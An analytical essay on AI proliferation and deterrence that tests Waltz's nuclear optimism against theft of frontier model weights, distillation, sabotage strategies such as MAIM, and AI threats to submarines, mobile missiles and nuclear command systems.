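A thief could gain more time than these figures suggest. The 3.4-month figure is measured back from an open model to the first closed model that did as well. A thief would take the best closed model available and keep the lead until an open model caught up. In the table, the first closed model to score as high as Kimi K2.6 is Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. But a state that had stolen GPT-5 would have kept its lead over open models for about eight months. Closed models improve in jumps, so a thief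 who stole one just after a jump would gain more time than the average.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in October 2026 that open models trail frontier models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Theft would therefore save a state more time in cyber, where AI has obvious military uses, than the average lag suggests.

Theft has other advantages over waiting. The thief can choose the model, perhaps one that its developer considers too dangerous to release widely, and rivals may not know that the thief has it. Theft also doesn't depend on Moonshot and other companies continuing to give away their best models. But waiting costs nothing, breaks no law and gives nobody a reason to retaliate. For a state with no AI industry and no urgent use in mind, a few months' lead hardly seems worth the risk.

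The gains are different for a state whose companies already train models close to the frontier. Those companies could train their own models on the stolen model's outputs, generating as many as their chips allowed, and the developer could not cut them off by closing an account. This would help them catch up and might improve every model they built afterwards. The state that gains most from theft could therefore be the runner-up in AI rather than the weak state Waltz usually had in mind.

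### What is known about theft

In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither report describes a state stealing the weights.

The clearest criminal case concerns the theft of methods. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of documents, including details of how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, describes the case in testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates a much stronger American response. He adds that insiders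 believe hostile states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. That claim comes from a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI and remains unproven. It could be true, since a skilled thief might go undetected for a long time, but that also makes it impossible for outsiders to verify.

In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through a contractor's access. The online essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several recent lapses at Anthropic. The group could use the model, but using a model through someone else's system does not give the user a copy, and the owner can end the access.

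Public evidence of illicit imitation is much stronger. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. This is often legitimate, but American companies forbid competitors to distill their models. According to Mahmood, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and over 13 million of those exchanges came from the Chinese developer MiniMax. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios said the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

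In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said which American models each had copied from. According to CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development.

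Mahmood concedes that the effect of these campaigns is hard to estimate, but he thinks they may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, since independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. However, a steady lag could also come from Chinese companies learning from published research and seeing which products succeed.

An imitator also needs far more chips and skilled staff than a thief does, because it has to train its own model. DeepSeek became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this covered only the final run, and that analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Distillation narrows the gap between countries that already build large models, but it doesn't provide a large model to a country that can't build one.

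### How well developers guard the weights

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. The scale does not certify that any company has reached a given level.

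*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3 and concludes that they could not keep out a nation-state. If that is right, a capable and determined state could probably steal the weights, whether or not one has already done so. The estimate is hard to check, though. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that companies do not publicly state which level they meet, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably verify a leading developer's security claims.

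Reaching the top levels would be expensive and would restrict researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew up a parallel scale for training methods, expect its top two levels to require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They think some of these measures may be impossible without government help. A company competing to release its next model has a reason to put these measures off.

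### Theft and Waltz's conditions

Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread gradually so that states would have time to adjust. A state with no frontier model could steal one in an afternoon, and several states could steal the same model in the same month. A thief could also pass its copy on or lose it to criminals.

AI already spreads suddenly without theft. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, every government with a suitable server could obtain a model about as capable as GPT-5, so the world had no time to get used to one new owner before the next appeared. Waltz's condition that the spread be gradual therefore already fails for models a few months behind the frontier. Theft would make it fail at the frontier too, perhaps in secret, in which case other states would not know they had anything to adjust to.

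Theft also lets a state skip the kind of long effort that Waltz counted on to keep the least capable governments from getting nuclear weapons. Breaking into a well-defended company takes skill at espionage, but that skill is little evidence that a state can handle the model it steals. The state may not even need that skill if an employee is willing to sell the model.

Defenders of Waltz can reply that running a model well still takes compute and skill, which is true for any government that wants AI throughout its economy. Thousands of chips are expensive, hard to hide and useless without people to keep them running. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that much of AI policy relies on powerful models needing huge data centres, because then only a few organizations can have them and governments can see who they are.

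The reply is much weaker for narrow uses. Almost any state can obtain one server, and engineers who have run large open models have probably learned most of what they need to run a stolen one. Hardware requirements may also fall. Kembery expects smaller models to gain abilities that once required much larger ones, though he warns that this progress could stall. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. A thief does not pay for training, but smaller models also take fewer chips to run.

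A state that steals a frontier model still needs chips to run it, but this barrier doesn't exclude the same governments as the difficulty of building a model. It mainly keeps out those that can't afford chips or can't find a seller, whether or not they are competent. A rich and careless government could buy the chips, steal the model and start using it with very little idea of how it goes wrong.

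## Whether AI capability can deter attack

Waltz argues that nuclear states are safe because their enemies expect a terrible punishment for attacking them. A stolen frontier model would help a government in a war, but it would deter attack in the same way only if it let that government threaten a comparable punishment.

### How bad the punishment has to be

A threat of retaliation deters an attack when

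*s* × *r* × *D* > *G*

where *s* is the chance that the victim's force survives the attack, *r* is the chance that the victim then uses it, *D* is the damage it would do, and *G* is what the attacker hopes to gain. All four are the attacker's estimates, so a force that the attacker doesn't know about deters nobody. The formula also assumes that leaders weigh a small chance of disaster in exact proportion, and frightened leaders may give it more weight than that.

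Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. The attacker might see a 90% chance of destroying the victim's whole nuclear force, and an 80% chance that a stunned victim would not fire any weapons that survived. That still leaves a 2% chance of retaliation and an expected loss of 20, which is more than the gain of 10. If the attacker would lose only 20 from retaliation, the victim needs a better than even chance of surviving and hitting back to deter the attack.

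| Damage *D* | *s* × *r* must exceed, when *G* = 10 | If *s* and *r* are equal, each must exceed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 20 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 100% (impossible) | 100% (impossible) |

Waltz was relaxed about small and crude arsenals because he thought even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build human-level AI, applies similar reasoning to a nuclear first strike. The attacker wins a prize *V* if it destroys the whole arsenal, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers damage *D*, and it loses *I* by striking in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is zero, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize above 111 when *D* is 1,000, but only above about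 2 when *D* is 20.

### What has to survive

Model weights survive an attack well. Even a very large model fits on a consumer drive, so a government can keep copies in bank vaults, embassies and submarines. Suppose it hides 20 copies, and the enemy has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. It would be lower if one spy could get a list of all the locations.

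But a state can't retaliate with only a drive in a vault. A cyberattack also requires a working server, people to run it, and a way into the enemy's networks, which the enemy may find and close at any time. If the weights have a 99% chance of surviving, the server and its staff 90%, and the access 50%, the chance that all of them survive is about 45%. With *D* at 20 and *G* at 10, that isn't enough to deter an attack, even if the enemy is certain that the state would retaliate if it could.

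Large data centres are much harder to protect than weights. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, the attacks caused structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems then caused further damage. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then listed further targets, including dozens of sites belonging to American companies such as Google and Microsoft.

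American nuclear weapons and American AI did not deter Iran from hitting an American company's data centres. The strikes are a weak test of deterrence, because Iran was already under American and Israeli attack and the data centres were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. They are better evidence that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action.

How much a first strike on a state's computing hardware would weaken its deterrent depends on how the state planned to retaliate. One hidden server may be enough for a few prepared cyberattacks. But a state that needs tens of thousands of chips to run its hacking teams and drone fleets has a force nearly as exposed as the Egyptian air force in 1967, when Israel destroyed most of it on the ground.

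### How much harm AI could do

Past cyberattacks have done far less damage than a nuclear attack would. In 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House put the cost at more than $10 billion. Better AI could make such attacks larger, more frequent and harder to stop. A state considering an attack would have to take seriously the possibility that retaliation would cause blackouts lasting weeks, which would kill people. But it would still face a wide range of possible losses, many of them bearable, whereas Waltz's argument for nuclear deterrence relied on a punishment that was obviously unbearable.

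The credibility of the threat is also a problem. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have indicated the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons would have to expect nuclear retaliation if it used AI to black out American cities, so its threat to do so is hard to believe. A state with nuclear weapons could make the threat more convincingly, but it already has a deterrent.

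Large numbers of cheap autonomous drones could destroy an invading army's vehicles and supply lines, which might protect a small country very well. In Waltz's terms, this is mostly defence rather than deterrence, because it works by making the invasion fail. The attacker has to estimate whether the drones will work and how long they will last, and Waltz thought governments made such estimates badly. Drones can also bomb cities, but with conventional explosives this takes a long campaign, and the attacker can shoot many of them down.

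A biological weapon could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon, and some analysts fear that AI will help states invent new ones. The deterrent would then be the pathogen, not the AI used to make it. A contagious disease can also spread back to the country that released it, so an enemy might doubt that the country would ever use it.

Attacks are easier to deter when the attacker has little to gain. If an attacker would gain 1 from attacking and lose 20 from retaliation, a chance of retaliation just over 5% is enough to deter it. Frontier AI might therefore discourage a neighbour from border raids or minor sabotage but do little to deter an enemy that wants the whole country.

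### Showing the weapon

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, only made its next bomb more believable. A cyberattack, by contrast, usually depends on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Once an attacker uses the flaw, even in a demonstration, the maker can find and repair it. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a study of how much sabotage would delay AI development, calls cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "one-shot weapons" for this reason.

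Frontier AI may partly solve this problem. If a model finds new software flaws every week, its owner can reveal one and keep others in reserve, demonstrating a general skill without giving away a particular plan. But the target can also use AI to search its own software, and it knows roughly what to look for from the demonstration.

Theft makes deterrence harder. A government that has secretly stolen a model has a reason to stay quiet, but enemies who don't know it has the model have no reason to fear it. If the government announces the theft, the original developer knows which model it is facing. The developer has the same weights and probably more compute, so it can use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own country's systems. A country whose bomb design has been stolen cannot use the design to protect itself in this way.

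Rivals may also disagree about who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Each side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting a good chance of winning. This is close to the miscalculation of 1914, a kind of error that Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made nearly impossible.

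### Weapons that fight each other

Waltz took his point about missiles and battleships from Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist. An AI system that attacks computers has to fight the defender's AI, just as a battleship has to fight other battleships. An autonomous drone may have to fight newer drones and AI-controlled jammers.

The damage an AI capability can threaten shrinks as the defender's AI improves. Suppose this damage halves every year and the attacker stands to gain 10 from attacking. A threat worth 20 initially deters only if the capability has more than a 50% chance of surviving the attack and being used. After a year the threat is worth 10 and no longer deters, even if retaliation is certain. A threat worth 1,000 would take more than six years to fall that far. Nuclear weapons threaten so much damage that they could lose most of their power and still deter, and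 their power doesn't decline nearly this fast.

The decline could be slower in practice. Hospitals, water companies and power grids often run old software that they can't easily take offline to repair. An attacker with last year's model could still get in, even against a defender with the newest model, because the attacker only has to beat the worst-maintained system. Old AI therefore keeps some of its value as a threat, as an old missile does. But defenders may also use better models to fix these systems, and an attacker can't be sure in advance how many they have fixed.

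Waltz argued that a state with enough nuclear weapons to deter attack need not keep up with its rivals' advances, and the only exception he made was for a breakthrough in missile defence. Every new frontier AI model could bring a comparable breakthrough, so anyone relying on a stolen model to deter attack would have to keep stealing newer ones.

### Threatening sabotage instead

A government that can't punish an attack might still stop a rival from getting far enough ahead to launch one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built *Superintelligence Strategy* around this idea. A state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, might be able to dominate all the others. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. The paper therefore predicts that rivals will disable any project that seems close to success, and argues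 that fear of this could keep every state from trying.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under mutual assured destruction the threat is retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM it is sabotage while the rival is still developing its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It is closer to a preventive attack, because the saboteur is usually acting against power the rival may have later.

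MAIM avoids some of the problems with AI retaliation because the saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. It doesn't have to admit responsibility either, since a developer whose training runs keep failing has a reason to reconsider, regardless of who caused the failures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason why states might want to act early. It assumes that the first state to control human-level AI would dominate every field so completely that the loser could no longer retaliate. This strong assumption is false if the loser's nuclear weapons still work.

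For MAIM to work, a state must detect a dangerous project in time, convince the rival that it will act, and be able to hit something important to the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think all of this is possible today. Most AI companies have such poor security that a capable intelligence service can see what they are doing. A government can begin with minor sabotage and escalate to cyberattacks and physical strikes if the rival continues. The targets are expensive, the data centres produce too much heat to bury easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

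Mutual deterrence also appeals to people who fear the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race speeds up both sides, whereas mutual deterrence slows both down.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney imagines that the United States is ahead in AI and China is considering sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The estimates are personal judgements, and raising or lowering each by ten percentage points changes the result to 39% or 15%.

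### Would the threat change the rival's mind?

In a 2025 RAND response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. The state would lose the project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

A simple expected-value calculation supports this objection. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *m* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the state's losses from sabotage beyond the project itself. Racing is worthwhile when (1 − *m*)*W* is greater than *mC*. If *W* is 100 and *C* is 20, sabotage must have more than an 83% chance of success to deter the state. If *C* is zero, as the objection supposes, only certain success deters it. Nuclear deterrence can work with a less certain threat because the punishment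 is so large.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races anyway, because the state has to spend money protecting its data centres, which slows it down, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They also want governments to reserve their threats for especially dangerous methods, chiefly what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A state could then give up the recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. That raises *C*, because a state that went ahead would risk losing data centres that its ordinary businesses also need. This is a good answer if the state believes it can stay competitive without the recursion.

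### Detection and red lines

An intelligence service can see a data centre from the air, but it also has to know what the computers inside are doing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic, warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections. Delaney thinks this slower pace would probably give China time to notice, but he adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. They could fail to see the importance of reports even from excellent spies inside American companies.

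A line drawn at recursion would also be hard to enforce because it is unclear when it has been crossed. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. If people's share of the research shrinks gradually, there may be no visible point at which it reaches zero. Delaney points out that the United States could increase its computing power and its training runs in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

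Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without precise limits. Laws constrain people through vague words such as "reasonable", and nobody has tried to find out exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before NATO shot it down, but the possibility still restrains it. These comparisons support MAIM less than they seem to, because Russia loses very little by keeping its jets at home. An AI company improves its models because customers pay for them, so any step that might cross the line is also one its government wants.

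Threatening sabotage may make misjudgement more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND response's warning that because nobody can tell when a rival's AI has become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway. But a government that adopts MAIM also has to draw up sabotage plans and train units for them, and its armed forces may have their own reasons to favour carrying them out.

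Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, which published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), has said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

### Escalation

Minor sabotage is easy to imagine, since states already break into each other's computers. Delaney's further steps include hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Each step would do more to stop the project than the one before, and be more likely to start a war.

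Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that a government might take the risk if it saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their comparison with Iran is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

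Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM will depend on threats of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### How much an attack would delay

Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the number of targets at several dozen, but some contain several buildings that an attacker would have to destroy separately.

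The study uses a quantitative model to estimate what such an attack would achieve. The model projects how much compute each country will have and how quickly better methods will let the same compute achieve more. It then removes part of a country's compute and measures how much later that country reaches a given level of AI. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's present compute causes little delay, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before.

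As a simplified example, suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it but leaves the factories intact. If deliveries continue as planned, the country regains its original stock in about 11 months. It reaches twice that stock only about six months later than it would have without the attack, and the delay keeps shrinking after that.

Attacking the factories works much better, since only a handful make the most advanced chips. In the model, this raises the longest delay nearly tenfold. But such an attack works best early, when there is little evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

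In the model, the rival's government can also give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to its leading AI company, which almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. Suppose that company had 20% of the country's chips and an attack destroyed 70% of the country's total. Nine-tenths of the remainder would be 27% of the original total, so the company would have more chips than before the attack.

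Overall, the study estimates that physical attacks would delay superintelligence by one to five years, and by no more than three if they come in the last year before it. It assumes that the rival is determined to rebuild and can afford to, although private investors might refuse to fund new data centers after an attack. It also considers only attacks on compute. Within those limits, it suggests that MAIM could postpone superintelligence but not prevent it indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than this, since they want MAIM to last only until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

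The study also finds that an American strike on China would be very difficult, but a Chinese strike on the United States would be almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them. China is therefore less able to carry out sabotage, though it has the stronger motive. Destroying the factories that supply American companies would also cut off chips that China imports or smuggles.

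### Protecting AI or leaving it exposed

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. He argues that peace held because neither superpower could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to carry one out. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, that each hide, disperse and strengthen its data centres, and that each keep the means to retaliate. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would tempt a government to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

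Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists measures that would suit supporters of MAIM, such as governments building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

Each position makes sense if its assumption about how superintelligence will arrive is correct. If it arrives gradually, well-protected data centres reduce tensions, because no government gains much by striking first. If it arrives suddenly, the same protection could let one state finish developing it without rivals being able to intervene. Leaving data centres exposed has a drawback in either case, because the weaknesses that let a rival government in would also help thieves and criminals.

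### What theft does to MAIM

Theft helps MAIM by making rivals easier to monitor. A spy who can copy a company's newest model can probably also learn how much of its research is automated, and may be able to damage the next training run. A government that knows its rival is still months away from superintelligence has less reason to strike in a panic. This advantage may not last, since a company that discovers a theft will improve its security, which will also make it harder to monitor.

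Theft can also make sabotage unnecessary. Delaney suggests that if China can keep stealing weights even during a very rapid advance, the American lead may never become large enough to fear. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes a similar argument, that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. But Delaney also argues that China might not be able to keep up even with the same models, because the United States has more compute and could run many more copies and improve them faster.

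How many targets a theft adds depends on who steals the model. A poor country with one server could misuse a stolen model but could hardly use it to build superintelligence, so other states would have little reason under MAIM to target that country. But a stolen model could bring a country with large data centres close enough to the frontier to attempt a recursion. If a saboteur has a 90% chance of stopping any one project, its chance of stopping all four of a group is only about 66%, assuming the attempts are independent. Destroying the original developer's data centres would not help much, because copies of its best model would be running elsewhere.

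Strong security could prevent new rivals from appearing while making existing ones more afraid of each other. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of both sabotaging its rivals' projects and stealing their best models.

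## What AI does to existing nuclear deterrents

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, already have nuclear weapons, so an optimist can argue that frontier AI is spreading among states that deter each other anyway. The theft of a frontier model might change who wins small wars, but it would not let one great power conquer another. This argument holds only if AI leaves each state's second-strike force secure.

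In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways a state could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles its rival launches.

A surprise attack would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance against each.

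The attacker also can't rehearse the attack, because it would combine thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He therefore doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was.

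### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at sea at the same moment.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, from detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. To threaten a whole fleet, these sensors would have to cover vast areas, track each submarine continuously, and work despite jamming and decoys. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined AI, quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI that helps sonar operators pick out a submarine's sounds offered a real improvement, though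 a small one. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today. Winter-Levy also cites Stefanick (2025), who expects in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

A rapid acceleration in research could upset such forecasts. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI is making undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching a point otherwise expected in 2130. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years ahead of the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service.

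Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, so we can't use it to predict what a century of progress would make visible. If physics limits how far a submarine's sound carries, faster research will reach that limit sooner but won't get past it. AI could also speed up work on quieter submarines and better decoys. The example raises a greater worry about timing, because a navy can't replace its submarines as quickly as a rival might improve the software used to find them.

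In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less confident that submarines will stay hidden. He imagines a state with a large AI lead launching many radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes. Other satellites would use pulses of light to find submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. But Sanchez's doubts concern the near term, while Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s, so both could be right.

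A fleet could also be vulnerable for a limited time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy thinks that even then the United States was never close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force.

### Finding mobile missiles

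China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI model to recognize them.

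The area an attacker must cover to destroy a mobile launcher depends on how far the launcher can drive between its last sighting and the arrival of a warhead. A launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes. If better AI and faster weapons cut the delay to ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres, and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area.

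To disarm a country this way, an attacker would have to track every launcher deep inside its territory, tell the launchers from decoys, and destroy them within minutes or hours. The defender could cover roads with netting, build more decoys, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think new technologies could together expose mobile forces, but also provide new ways to deceive an attacker and better warning of an attack. Land-based mobile missiles, which the United States, Britain and France don't have, still look easier to find than submarines.

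### Stopping the missiles

A missile defence that stopped every warhead would make the survival of a rival's weapons irrelevant. But if one submarine escapes and fires 200 warheads, a defence that stops 99% of them lets two through on average. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 200, the defence needs a 99.95% chance of stopping each one, even if the attacker uses no decoys.

AI could predict incoming missiles' paths, help tell warheads from decoys, and design cheaper interceptors. However, Winter-Levy points out that an AI system has to learn what enemy decoys look like, and enemies have good reason to hide or falsify that information. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every bomb. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, or rely on weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing.

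Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept missile defence from working. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating engineering and office work. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side that builds interceptors would win.

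That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and decoys cost much less than either. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would make their products only two or three times cheaper. He also expects parts and production to become cheaper, which is plausible but is another uncertain assumption.

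### Breaking the chain of command

An attacker might stop a state from ordering the use of its nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. The American system for controlling nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and flying command posts, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. AI could help hackers get into the computers used to control the weapons, though it won't help a bomb reach a bunker that deep.

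To prevent retaliation, the hackers would have to enter several well-guarded networks, stay there unnoticed, and disable them all at the right moment. They couldn't test their software on the real networks without risking discovery. Fearon adds that operators would eventually restore communications, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime. Air-gapping (keeping a computer off outside networks) would make the hackers' task harder.

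Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to judge because outsiders can't inspect these networks. An attacker might disable many weapons at once by exploiting one shared software flaw, which would make the odds of success much better than the earlier calculation suggests.

Some nuclear states have made plans that would allow them to retaliate even if an attack killed their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to get a launch order through even if its leaders were dead, though accounts differ about how automatic it was and whether it was ever fully in service.

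### Two dangers

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what would happen if one country were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, that country won't rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. They also argue that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, everyone is in danger, whichever country builds it first.

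In the first case, the winner could still fight proxy wars more successfully. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it might lose much of its influence abroad if it lost the AI race. Its own territory would probably remain safe. Wars could become more common without making nuclear war much more likely, roughly as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

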